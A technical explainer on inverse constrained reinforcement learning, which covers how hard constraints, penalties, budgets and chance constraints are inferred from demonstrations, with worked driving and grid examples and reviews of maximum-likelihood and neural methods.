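# Inferring hard constraints and soft costs from demonstrations: inverse constrained reinforcement learning

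## Rewards, constraints and penalties: the background

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers unstated rules from behaviour. A researcher records an agent (a driver, a robot, a person walking across a room), assumes the agent's goal is known, and looks for restrictions that would explain why the agent did not pursue it in the most direct way.

Suppose a camera records a driver on a thousand trips, and the driver never crosses the solid white line in the middle of the road. Slow lorries delay the driver by several minutes on many of the trips, and the opposite lane is often empty. Something evidently keeps the driver in lane, but the recordings don't show whether the driver would cross for a large enough reason, such as getting an injured passenger to hospital. The driver might refuse even then, or might consider a crossing about as bad as an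 hour's delay and never have faced a delay that long.

Written rules do not settle whether a constraint is hard or soft either. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* forbid British drivers to cross a double white line whose nearer line is solid, except to enter a side road, pass a stationary vehicle, or overtake a bicycle or horse moving at 10 mph or less. The government guide *Road markings* allows only emergency crossings of the continuous line that closes off a motorway lane. A rule with listed exceptions can still be a hard constraint, since a driver can treat "never cross unless a parked van blocks the lane" as absolute. The emergency exception is closer to a trade-off, because someone has to judge how much is at stake. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues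 (2021) start from the same kind of case, asking whether people always follow traffic rules or break the speed limit in an emergency.

### Rewards and inverse reinforcement learning

The usual description of such behaviour is a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state, and a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the driver, the state might hold the car's position and speed and the traffic around it. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions on one trip, and its total reward is

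R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an agent that presumably pursues its goal reasonably well, and recovers a reward that explains them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The main difficulty is that many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations, because it makes every policy equally good.

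Scobee and Sastry also argue that some requirements, such as not hitting pedestrians, are more naturally expressed as prohibitions than as terms in a reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning therefore keeps the reward fixed and infers the prohibition. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the task as recovering the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. This known reward, without the missing constraint, is called the nominal reward.

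Most methods work in a loop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent looking for the shortest path across a grid. Without constraints, the agent heads straight for the goal. The demonstrator took a detour, so the algorithm forbids the region that the agent used and the demonstrator avoided. The agent then plans again under the new constraint, and the two steps alternate until its path matches the demonstration.

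### Hard constraints

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a), which is never negative, and a threshold ε. The agent still maximises reward, but only among policies that satisfy

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε,

where E stands for the average over trajectories. Liu and colleagues call the constraint hard when ε equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which researchers usually set to zero. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of zero leaves no room for even one costly trip. Reward does not appear in the condition, so no amount of it can compensate for a violation.

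Scobee and Sastry write a hard constraint as a set of forbidden state-action pairs, which they remove from the agent's options. Their example is a general car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be unable to exceed 4 m/s². Both limits enter the model in the same form, although the first is a legal rule and the second a physical limit. A record of behaviour contains no violations of either, and the formalism does not show which one the driver could have broken.

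Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) still use the same definition in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, where the constraint must hold at every time step with probability 1.

### Three things called "soft"

The term "soft constraint" is much less settled than "hard constraint". Researchers use it to mean a penalty, a budget constraint or a chance constraint, and an agent behaves differently under each.

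A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward for each violation. Glazier and colleagues use "soft" in this sense. In their work, the agent's actual reward is the nominal reward minus a penalty that reflects how serious the violation is, so a large enough gain outweighs the penalty.

A budget constraint is the inequality above with ε larger than the minimum. It limits the average total cost, so single trips can exceed the limit. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, explain it with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy", which applies to every trip as a hard constraint but only to the average trip as a budget constraint. An agent that uses 2, 2 and 5 units on three trips averages exactly 3, so it meets the budget but breaks the hard rule once. An analyst can also write the limit of 3 as a hard constraint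 in the standard form by having the state record the energy used so far, assigning a cost of 1 to any action that takes the total past 3, and setting the threshold to zero.

When the gains from violation rise everywhere, an agent facing a fixed penalty breaks the rule more often, while an agent on a budget keeps the same average rate of violation and breaks the rule where it gains most. Within a single task, however, penalties and budgets are closely related. The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the penalty per unit of cost that makes an unconstrained agent maximising r − λc behave like one with a budget constraint in that task. Its value depends on the task, which matters later for telling an absolute rule from one with a high but finite penalty.

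A chance constraint limits the probability that an action leads to a forbidden state. It is meant for environments where outcomes are partly random. On an icy road a driver may slide over the line whatever they do, and Gaurav and colleagues note that in such settings the probability of a violation can rarely be brought down to zero. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, write the condition as

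P(next state = x | present state, action) ≤ ψ(x) for every forbidden state x.

The ban is strict when ψ(x) = 0, and there is no constraint when ψ(x) = 1. An action whose risk exceeds the limit is excluded whatever its reward, as under a hard constraint. But the limit applies to each step separately, so the total risk over many steps can be much higher. If each of twenty steps carries an independent 10% risk of entering a forbidden state, every step respects a limit of ψ = 0.1, but the probability of at least one entry is about 88%.

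The meaning of "soft" varies across the literature. Gaurav and colleagues note that the constraints Glazier and colleagues learn do not correspond to the soft constraints of constrained Markov decision processes. Engineers who build safe controllers use the word in yet another way. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) applies "soft" to techniques such as reward shaping, which tolerate some violations, and recommends using them in training, with strict safety filters in operation. Here "soft" describes how an engineer enforces a rule, even if the rule itself is absolute.

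### A model of an imperfect demonstrator

To infer anything from demonstrations, an analyst needs a model of how goals produce behaviour. Perfect optimisation is a poor choice, since one small detour would then rule out the true reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were working with driving data, which they describe as inherently noisy and imperfect, and they proposed an alternative that most of the later methods adopt. The principle of maximum entropy selects, among all the probability distributions that match the observed averages, the one that assumes the least beyond them. The result is the maximum-entropy demonstrator, for whom a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises:

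P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of exp(β R(τ)) over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β measures how closely the agent optimises the reward. At β = 0 the agent picks trajectories at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry, like many after them, leave β out of their formulas by absorbing it into the scale of the reward. The model represents a hard constraint by assigning zero probability to every trajectory that breaks it.

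This simple form is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. For random environments, McPherson and colleagues use a variant called maximum causal entropy, in which the agent chooses each action based on what it has seen so far, without knowing how future chance events will turn out.

### Two routes

A small example makes the difference between a penalty and a hard constraint exact. Two roads lead to the same town. The shorter one involves crossing a solid line and earns the driver g more reward than the longer, permitted one. Call this extra reward g the temptation. Crossing also carries a penalty w. If the permitted route is worth r, the forbidden one is worth r + g − w, and a maximum-entropy driver with β = 1 crosses with probability

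P(cross) = exp(r + g − w) / [ exp(r) + exp(r + g − w) ] = 1 / (1 + exp(w − g)).

The value r cancels, leaving only the gap between penalty and temptation. Liu and colleagues use a similar pair of paths, worth 10 and 9, so the temptation g is 1. With no penalty, a driver takes the forbidden route on 73% of trips and the permitted one on 27%, so a single trip along the permitted route is weak evidence of any rule. With a penalty of 5, the driver takes the forbidden route on 1.8% of trips. These trips are mistakes by the driver's own standards, because the forbidden route is now worth 4 less than the permitted one. If the penalty stays at 5 and the temptation rises to 5, the driver takes the forbidden route half the time, and at a temptation of 8, about 95% of the time.

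For other values of β, the exponent becomes β(w − g). A very large β turns the curve into a step, so the driver always crosses when g is greater than w and never when g is less than w. At β = 0, the driver crosses with probability 1/2 whatever the penalty.

A hard constraint is the limit as w grows without bound, where the probability of crossing goes to zero for every temptation. Any finite penalty leaves some chance of crossing, and a large enough temptation makes crossing the more likely choice. With w = 10 and g = 1, the chance of crossing is only about one in 8,100, so a set of a thousand filmed trips would have a nearly 90% chance of containing no crossings.

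### Why most methods take the reward as known

The formula also shows why most of this literature assumes that the reward is known. Suppose the driver crosses on 1.8% of trips, so w − g = 4. If the analyst knows that the forbidden route saves time worth 1, the penalty must be 5. Without that knowledge, the same record fits a driver who follows no rule (w = 0) but enjoys the scenery on the longer road, so that the short one is worth 4 less to them (g = −4). Gaurav and colleagues say they fix the reward because it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both.

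Scobee and Sastry describe two sources for the nominal reward. It can be a generic goal, such as reaching the destination in the least time, or the analyst can learn it by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. They learned it from people walking across an open floor, then looked for the effect of an obstacle placed there afterwards. With either source, any error carries over in full to the estimated penalty, so if the analyst overstates the temptation to break the constraint by 2, the penalty will also be 2 too high.

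Even with a correct reward, demonstrations do not determine a unique set of constraints, because banning a place that nobody wants to visit leaves behaviour almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the problem as ill-posed, and most methods, starting with the first maximum-likelihood algorithm, add a preference for small sets of constraints.

Some researchers try to learn the reward and the constraint together, which, according to the survey, requires other assumptions. Liu and Zhu (2022) restrict both functions to weighted sums of given features, which lets them prove that the constraint is unique. Jang and colleagues (2023) choose the task's features by hand and attribute the rest of the learned reward to the constraint. Lindner and colleagues (2024) do without the reward by counting a policy as safe only if its average features are a mixture of the demonstrated ones, but the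 learner can then perform very badly on new tasks. The standard setting still assumes a known reward. Zhang and colleagues do so in their main formulation and treat an unknown reward in an appendix.

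## From 2018: inferring rules that no demonstrator broke

An analyst who knows the driver's reward can work out which trips would have earned a higher reward than the one the driver took. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) used such trajectories to infer unknown rules without any recorded violations. If a demonstrator picks the best permitted trajectory, then any trajectory that earns more and respects all the limits the analyst already knows must break a rule the analyst does not know.

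### Better trajectories that nobody took

The method needs to know the reward, how the system responds to its controls, the limits on those controls, and the start and goal of each task. It divides the space into G cells and looks for a label O(z) for each cell z, 0 for safe and 1 for forbidden, subject to two conditions:

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells on each demonstration,

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells on each better trajectory.

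An integer program, an optimisation over whole-number variables, then finds labels that satisfy both. Most of the work goes into finding the better trajectories. Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one better trajectory, moves a random distance in a random direction through the space of trajectories while staying among the better ones, and repeats. In the long run, this samples the set evenly.

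The second condition is weak because it shows that the trajectory contains a forbidden cell, but not which cell it is. If a better trajectory has T steps and starts and ends in cells known to be safe, it rules out only the labellings in which all T − 2 cells in between are safe. For ten steps, that is one labelling in 256. The sampler can rule out more by changing only one point of the demonstration. If the changed trajectory has a higher reward, the new point must be forbidden, which rules out half of the labellings.

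Such one-point improvements exist only at the edge of a forbidden region. To establish that a state is forbidden, the learner has to know that every other state on the trajectory is safe, including the ones just before and after it. Chou and colleagues use this to prove that a learner can be certain a state is forbidden only if it lies within one time step of the region's boundary. With continuous trajectories, the learner can be certain only about the boundary itself. People walking round a pond can therefore reveal its shoreline, but inferring that the middle is also off limits requires a further assumption, for example that forbidden regions have no holes.

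In a small test on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations alone leave 256 of them, and adding the better trajectories leaves 3. More demonstrations of the same kind would not reduce this further, because no task on the grid has a shorter path that goes through only one of the two cells still in doubt. The reward limits what anyone can learn here, and a reward based on path length is poorly suited to inferring constraints because a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter alternative.

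The results are better when the analyst knows which quantity the rule concerns. In another test, a simulated robot crosses hilly ground and slips if the slope reaches 0.05. When slope is the only quantity considered, the method recovers this limit exactly from one safe trajectory, on a scale with steps of 0.005.

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal, so they may have overlooked a trajectory that costs slightly less than theirs. For drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated paths costing less than 90% of the driver's own as certainly forbidden. The probability that a path was forbidden then fell linearly to zero as its cost rose from 90% to 100% of the driver's.

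Later work relaxed the requirements of this approach. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, do not need an exactly known reward or a demonstrator who finds the best overall trajectory. They use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that a trajectory must satisfy if no small permitted change would improve it. Their method classifies states as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or uncertain. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to make it informative about the uncertain states. Zhang and colleagues learn the system's dynamics from the demonstrations themselves, then use that model to generate better trajectories close to the demonstrated ones and treat them as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour.

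All of this assumes that the missing rule is hard. Chou and colleagues made that choice deliberately in 2018, arguing that a self-driving car must avoid collisions absolutely, not just be penalised for them. But the demonstrations alone do not support the choice. Suppose a driver who optimises perfectly takes the permitted road, although crossing the solid line would give 1 more unit of reward. The method concludes that crossing is forbidden, but a penalty of 1.5 would have produced the same trip.

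### The likelihood of a set of constraints

The integer program does not rank the consistent labellings. An analyst can add a preference, for instance for smooth regions, but has to invent it. Scobee and Sastry instead assumed a maximum-entropy demonstrator and ranked constraints by how probable they made the recorded behaviour.

Each candidate constraint forbids one state, one action in every state, or one feature, such as driving on a particular surface. If the constraints leave a state with no permitted actions, the algorithm also forbids every action that leads there, and repeats this until nothing changes. A car heading for a wall too fast to brake in time is therefore already in a forbidden state. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint inference in general recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures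 themselves.

For a set of constraints C, let I(τ, C) be 1 if trajectory τ respects all of them and 0 if it breaks any. With β absorbed into the reward, the maximum-entropy demonstrator follows τ with probability

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) I(τ, C) / Z(C), where Z(C) = Σ exp(R(τ)) I(τ, C).

The sum Z(C), known as the partition function, runs over all trajectories that the nominal model allows. For N independent demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N, the probabilities multiply:

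P(demonstrations | C) = [1 / Z(C)ᴺ] × Πᵢ exp(R(τᵢ)) I(τᵢ, C).

If all candidate sets are equally plausible beforehand, the most probable set is the one that maximises this expression. The rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are fixed, so C affects only the indicators and Z(C). The indicators must all equal 1, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0. Among the sets that meet this condition, the most probable is the one with the smallest Z(C).

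Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, put the last step in a convenient form. Let Φ(C) be the probability that an agent who knew nothing of the constraints would break at least one of them. Then

Z(C) = Z(∅) × (1 − Φ(C)),

where ∅ is the empty set of constraints. Imposing C therefore multiplies the likelihood by 1 / (1 − Φ(C))ᴺ. If an unconstrained agent would break a rule on half of its trips, ten demonstrations without a violation become 1,024 times more probable once the rule is in the model. The best set of constraints removes as much of the expected behaviour as possible without touching anything demonstrated. The most probable trajectories are those with the highest reward, so the method looks in much the same place as Chou and colleagues did, but it can now say how strongly each missing trajectory counts.

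Maximizing this likelihood can also produce too many bans. Each additional ban lowers Z(C) or leaves it unchanged, so a ban that doesn't rule out any demonstration never reduces the likelihood. An unrestricted search will therefore forbid every state-action pair that the demonstrations don't contain. If a driver never turned into a certain side street, for example, the search would ban that turn.

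Scobee and Sastry consider three options. The analyst can list plausible rules and search only those. The search can also include a penalty for each constraint, which Liu and colleagues write as subtracting α|C| from the objective, where |C| is the number of constraints and α is the penalty for each one. With this penalty, the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially. Scobee and Sastry adopt the third option, which is to add one constraint at a time and stop early.

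### Three roads

We can illustrate all of this by adding a third route, a muddy farm track, to the two-route example. The permitted road is worth 0, the crossing 1, and the farm track −3. The driver makes ten trips, all on the permitted road.

| Forbidden | Z(C) | Chance of the permitted road on one trip | Likelihood of all ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.768 | 26.5% | 0.0000017 |
| Farm track | 3.718 | 26.9% | 0.0000020 |
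| Crossing | 1.050 | 95.3% | 0.62 |
| Both | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Banning the crossing makes the record about 355,000 times more probable. Banning the farm track as well raises the likelihood to its maximum of 1, although the driver had little reason to use the track anyway. If only the crossing were banned, there would still be a 62% chance that none of the ten trips used the track.

### The greedy search and its stopping rule

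To choose the first constraint, the algorithm computes Φ for every candidate in one forward pass. The pass follows the nominal agent's probability from state to state and records the share of trajectories that have met each state, action or feature at least once. The standard algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues counts every visit, so a trajectory that passes through a cell three times counts three times. Scobee and Sastry modified it to count such a trajectory once. Their algorithm then discards any candidate that a demonstration breaks, accepts the remaining one with the largest Φ, recomputes the agent's expected behaviour under that constraint, and repeats the process.

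Choosing the best combination of k constraints is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks k sets to cover as much total weight as possible. Here each trajectory is an item, its weight is its probability, and a constraint covers the trajectories it rules out. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method for it is known, but picking the largest remaining gain each time comes reasonably close. Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, showed that the greedy choice always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible coverage. Scobee and Sastry carry the result over in a sharper form. After i picks, the algorithm has covered at least

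1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of what the best i constraints could cover, which is 100% for one pick, 75% for two and 70% for three. This is a guarantee about probability removed. A greedy set can meet it comfortably and still contain a rule that the demonstrator never followed.

The search also needs a reason to stop. A fixed target for the likelihood would be awkward, since the likelihood of a data set shrinks as demonstrations accumulate even if each one is equally well explained. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the observed one:

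D = Σ P_obs(τ) log [ P_obs(τ) / P(τ | C) ],

where P_obs(τ) is the share of demonstrations that followed τ. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce D by no more than a threshold d.

Substituting the formula for P(τ | C) cancels everything except the partition functions, so the reduction in D is −log(1 − Φ), with Φ now calculated under the constraints already accepted. A threshold of 0.1 therefore admits a new constraint only if trajectories that break it have a total probability above 9.5% under the current model. In the three-road case, the ban on crossing reduces D by 1.28 and is accepted. The ban on the farm track would reduce it by a further 0.05, so the search stops there, which is correct if the track is in fact open.

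The number of demonstrations does not appear in −log(1 − Φ), and this has a drawback. After a hundred trips without the farm track, coincidence is a poor explanation: a driver who was free to use it would have avoided it that long with a probability of only 0.8%. The reduction in D is still 0.05, and the algorithm still rejects the ban. Stocking and colleagues offer a supplement that does take account of sample size. If p is the prior probability that a single candidate constraint is real, Bayes' rule gives

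P(real | N trips without a violation) = p / [ p + (1 − Φ)ᴺ (1 − p) ].

(Their printed version has a minus sign where the rule requires a plus.) If p = 10% and we treat the ban on crossing as settled, the probability that the farm track is forbidden rises to 15% after ten trips and 93% after a hundred. The calculation covers one candidate at a time. Stocking and colleagues found that extending it to every combination quickly becomes intractable.

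### The 9-by-9 grid

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm in a simulated world of 81 cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, tries to take the shortest route to the bottom-right corner, and can move in eight directions. Some cells produce a "green" or a "blue" feature. The true model contained constraints on states, actions and features, and the researchers drew 100 demonstrations from it. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected a feature, an action and states in turn, and these matched the true constraints.

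Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten independent draws for each setting, and measured the share of selected constraints that were false. Lower thresholds produced more false positives, and larger samples produced fewer. The worst combination was a very low threshold with fewer than ten demonstrations. In that case, the model matched the recorded trips very closely by KL divergence, but many of the constraints it inferred were false. They chose a threshold of 0.1 as a reasonable balance and used it again for their recordings of volunteers walking round an obstacle.

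Both trends follow from the formulas. If a harmless action only just clears the threshold, so that 1 − Φ = exp(−d), the chance that N demonstrations all miss it by coincidence is about exp(−dN). With d = 0.1, this is 37% for ten demonstrations and less than one in 20,000 for a hundred. With d = 0.01, it is 37% even for a hundred demonstrations. At that value, with 81 cells and eight moves among the candidates, a few such coincidences are almost certain.

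The algorithm missed one true constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The demonstrators never made this move, but the goal lay to the right, so the nominal model predicted that even an agent free to make it would almost never do so. Adding the ban would therefore have explained almost nothing about the demonstrations.

The two-route formula gives the same result. If the forbidden road is worth 8 less than the permitted one even before any penalty, a driver under no rule takes it on 0.03% of trips, and a driver under an absolute ban never takes it. Telling the two drivers apart would take thousands of trips. Demonstrations reveal a rule only to the extent that the demonstrator would have gained by breaking it. Missing a rule can matter later, because a robot that used the inferred constraints and had to reach the upper-left corner would make the forbidden move at once.

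McPherson and colleagues ran into a related limit with 100 demonstrations on a grid where moves sometimes slip. The algorithm had found true constraints by its fifth pick, but its sixth was a spurious constraint on the border of the area the demonstrators had covered, and it missed true ones outside that area.

The method can do well on little data when the candidates are few and relevant to the task. Stocking and colleagues simulated a pendulum that had to reach a given angle and speed within five seconds using as little torque as possible, with one of 100 regions off limits. For most settings of their model, nine demonstrations were enough to place the forbidden region among the five most likely. The regions had to be the same size for the ranking to be fair. A larger region covers more of the places that a slightly clumsy demonstrator happened to miss, so it gets a larger Φ whether or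 not it is forbidden.

### No prices, and no exceptions

This method can infer only hard constraints, because each candidate constraint either removes an action or leaves it unchanged. None can allow an action but add a penalty for taking it.

Adding finite penalties to the list of candidates would not change much when the demonstrations contain no crossings. If crossing carries a penalty w and a temptation g, the likelihood of N trips without a crossing is 1 / (1 + exp(g − w))ᴺ. This rises with w and reaches 1 only when w is infinite, so maximum likelihood selects an absolute ban over any finite penalty. With the earlier penalty of 10 and temptation of 1, a thousand trips without a crossing have a likelihood of 0.88, against 1 under a ban. The data hardly distinguish the two, but the method reports the ban without indicating that the finite penalty fits nearly as well.

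The difference could matter in the medical use that Stocking and colleagues have in mind. They want to infer which joint positions patients with lower back pain avoid when standing up, and use this to locate the source of the pain. A patient may be physically unable to reach some positions and avoid others only because they hurt. The patient might well put up with that pain to catch a falling child, but the algorithm would mark both kinds of position as forbidden.

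A single violation has the opposite effect. Suppose a driver with only the two original roads takes the permitted one on 999 trips and crosses once, with a temptation of 1. Under a ban on crossing, the indicator for that trip is 0, so the likelihood of the whole record is 0. With no rule, the likelihood is about 10⁻⁵⁷⁰, which is still larger than 0. The method therefore drops the ban and reports that the driver is free to cross. A penalty of 8 would give this record a likelihood of about 1 in 2,700, but the search does not include penalties.

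One bad demonstration can mislead the earlier integer program just as easily. Chou and colleagues label every cell that a demonstration passes through as safe, and discard any trajectory previously classed as forbidden that contradicts this. They do this to correct errors that arise when the time points sampled from a trajectory skip some of the cells it passes through, but it would also let one careless crossing override the evidence from all the other demonstrations. McPherson and colleagues also exclude any set of constraints that a demonstration contradicts.

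Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method requires every demonstration to respect a constraint perfectly, and that it may otherwise learn a less restrictive set of constraints. They suggest relaxing this requirement for data that nobody has sorted into successes and failures, and several later methods do so. For random environments, they assume that whoever supplied the demonstrations has already selected ones that comply.

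Sorting does fix the likelihood, but it removes the trips that could show a rule to be soft. A driver with a penalty of 5 and a temptation of 1 crosses on about 18 trips in a thousand. Deleting those 18 as failures leaves 982 that look exactly like the trips of a driver who would never cross.

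## From 2020: neural constraint functions and environments with chance

Scobee and Sastry's search needs a finite list of candidate constraints and a model of how the environment responds to every action. For machines with many moving parts, neither is practical. The "half-cheetah", a simulated two-legged robot often used as a test in this field, has a state with 18 dimensions, and dividing each dimension into ten intervals would give 10¹⁸ cells. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list with a neural network and the model with a simulator they could sample from.

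### A network in place of a list

The network computes a feasibility function ζ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that action a is permitted in state s, and a value near 0 means that it is forbidden. The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product over its steps,

ζ(τ) = Πₜ ζ(sₜ, aₜ),

and this product replaces the all-or-nothing indicator in Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. For N demonstrations, the average log-likelihood becomes

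L = (1/N) Σᵢ [β R(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log Z, where Z = Σ exp(β R(τ)) ζ(τ).

An indicator jumps from 1 to 0, but the network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so small adjustments can improve L step by step. The direction of each adjustment is the gradient:

∇L = (average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the learner's trajectories).

The learner is an agent that pursues the known reward under the current ζ. Training raises feasibility in places the demonstrator visited and lowers it in places the learner visits. The two effects cancel where both visit equally often.

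In the two-route example with a temptation of 1, a learner that starts with ζ = 1 for crossing the line crosses it on 73% of trips. If the demonstrator never crosses, the gradient with respect to log ζ is −0.73. Once ζ falls to 0.01, the learner crosses on 2.6% of trips and the gradient shrinks to −0.026.

Training alternates between the learner and the network. The learner first trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward minus λ(1 − ζ), where the multiplier λ rises as long as the average cost exceeds a small budget. Its trajectories are then used to update the network. Retraining the learner after every update would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the network up to ten times on the same trajectories. They weight each step by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old one, and stop early if the feasibility function has changed too much for the old trajectories to be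 a fair sample. When they removed the weighting and the early stopping in tests on the half-cheetah, they found that both mattered.

To stop the network from forbidding everything outside the demonstrations, Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser to the objective,

−δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|,

summed over the demonstrations and the learner's trajectories, with δ set to 0.5 or 0.6. It rewards values near 1, so the network should forbid only what it needs to. But the sum covers only places that the demonstrator or the learner has visited. Elsewhere, the value of ζ depends on how the network happens to generalise.

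### Robots that prefer to walk backwards

The smallest test was a track on an 11-by-11 grid. The agent earned 3 points whenever it stepped onto a marked tile, which was meant to reward it for going round clockwise. Without a constraint, the agent collected more points by stepping back and forth over one tile. The method learned to go round the track from a single demonstration of 200 steps.

The larger tests used 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for the half-cheetah and 45 demonstrations of 500 steps for a four-legged "ant" with 113 state dimensions. Both robots earned reward for distance covered and could move backwards more easily, but the true constraint forbade positions below x = −3. Anwar and colleagues report that their learner matched the expert's performance on all three tasks, as did a competing method that adds log ζ directly to the reward and trains ζ to tell the expert's behaviour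 from the learner's. A plain classifier trained to make the same distinction did much worse.

The methods' results differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the ant's constraint to two other robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple "point" robot whose goal was to move in a circle of radius 10. For the point robot, they retrained the network on the ant's horizontal position alone. Only the constraints from their own method let the new robots reach expert-level reward. The constraints from the two rival methods forbade too much. Under them, the robots never broke the true rule but earned less than an agent that ignored it, even though a violation ended the episode. The ant's rule is a single straight boundary, so the transfer test shows little about more complicated shapes.

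### What a feasibility of 0.3 means

Anwar and colleagues set out to learn hard constraints only. In the likelihood, however, ζ multiplies exp(βR), so with β = 1 a feasibility of ζ has exactly the same effect as a penalty of

w = −log ζ.

A feasibility of 0.3 is equivalent to a penalty of 1.2. With that penalty, a maximum-entropy driver would cross the line on 45% of trips when the temptation is 1, and on 86% when it is 3. The network's output can approach 0 but never reach it, so the likelihood can include large penalties but no strict bans. Small penalties also add up over long trajectories. A feasibility of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps gives a total penalty of 10.

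When the learner is trained, however, the same 0.3 is treated as a cost of 0.7, and the average cost must stay within a budget close to zero. With a budget of 0.01, the learner can cross on at most 1.4% of trips however large the temptation, because λ rises until the average cost fits. When Anwar and colleagues transfer a constraint to another robot, they keep ζ and fit λ again, so a larger temptation leads to a larger λ. The strictness of the rule therefore comes from the budget the analyst chose, not from the demonstrations.

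Even the budget only approximates a hard constraint. If ζ never reaches 1, every action has some cost, and Anwar and colleagues point out that a budget of exactly zero would rule out every policy. They say they use a very small value, although their table of settings lists it as 0.0. If it were exactly zero, λ would keep rising throughout training. In their appendix, they argue that this kind of training recovers a strict ban, but their proof uses a separate λ for each trajectory, while the algorithm uses one λ for all of them.

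The two meanings give different values of ζ if demonstrators sometimes break the rule, which Anwar and colleagues assume they do not. Suppose 1% of the demonstrated trips cross the line, at a temptation of 1. Maximizing the likelihood alone would give ζ = 0.0037, a penalty of 5.6. In the full loop, ζ settles where the learner also crosses on 1% of trips. With a budget of 0.001, this requires a cost of 0.1 per crossing, so ζ = 0.9. The same demonstrations can produce a feasibility of 0.0037 or 0.9, depending on a setting unrelated to the demonstrator, so neither the ban nor the size of the soft cost can be inferred from the network.

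Liu and colleagues describe a more consistent version, which uses −log ζ as the cost throughout and multiplies it by a weight that sets how much it counts against the reward. The learned rule is then explicitly a penalty, and it becomes a ban only as the weight grows without limit or ζ approaches 0.

### When a careful agent slips

Anwar and colleagues use a likelihood that does not account for chance. In the icy road example, a method that assumes the demonstrations contain no violations would infer from a single slide over the line that crossing it is permitted.

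The ordinary maximum-entropy model has another problem in environments with chance, which *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, traces to the definition of entropy. The entropy of a trajectory adds the randomness of the environment to the randomness of the agent's choices, so an agent that maximises it favours actions with uncertain outcomes, including dangerous ones. Suppose two actions have the same average reward, but one always leads to the same place while the other leads to either of two places with equal probability. The ordinary model predicts that the agent will choose the uncertain action two times out of three. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's choices, so a model that uses it predicts each action half the time.

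McPherson and colleagues built their method for grids on causal entropy. Working backwards from the end of the task, they compute

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the permitted actions,

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The sum over actions covers the agent's choices, and the average over next states s′ accounts for chance outcomes it cannot control. Each new constraint removes some actions, which lowers V at the starting state and raises the likelihood of each demonstration from that state by a factor of exp(V before − V after). As in Scobee and Sastry's search, the algorithm adds the constraint with the largest effect and repeats.

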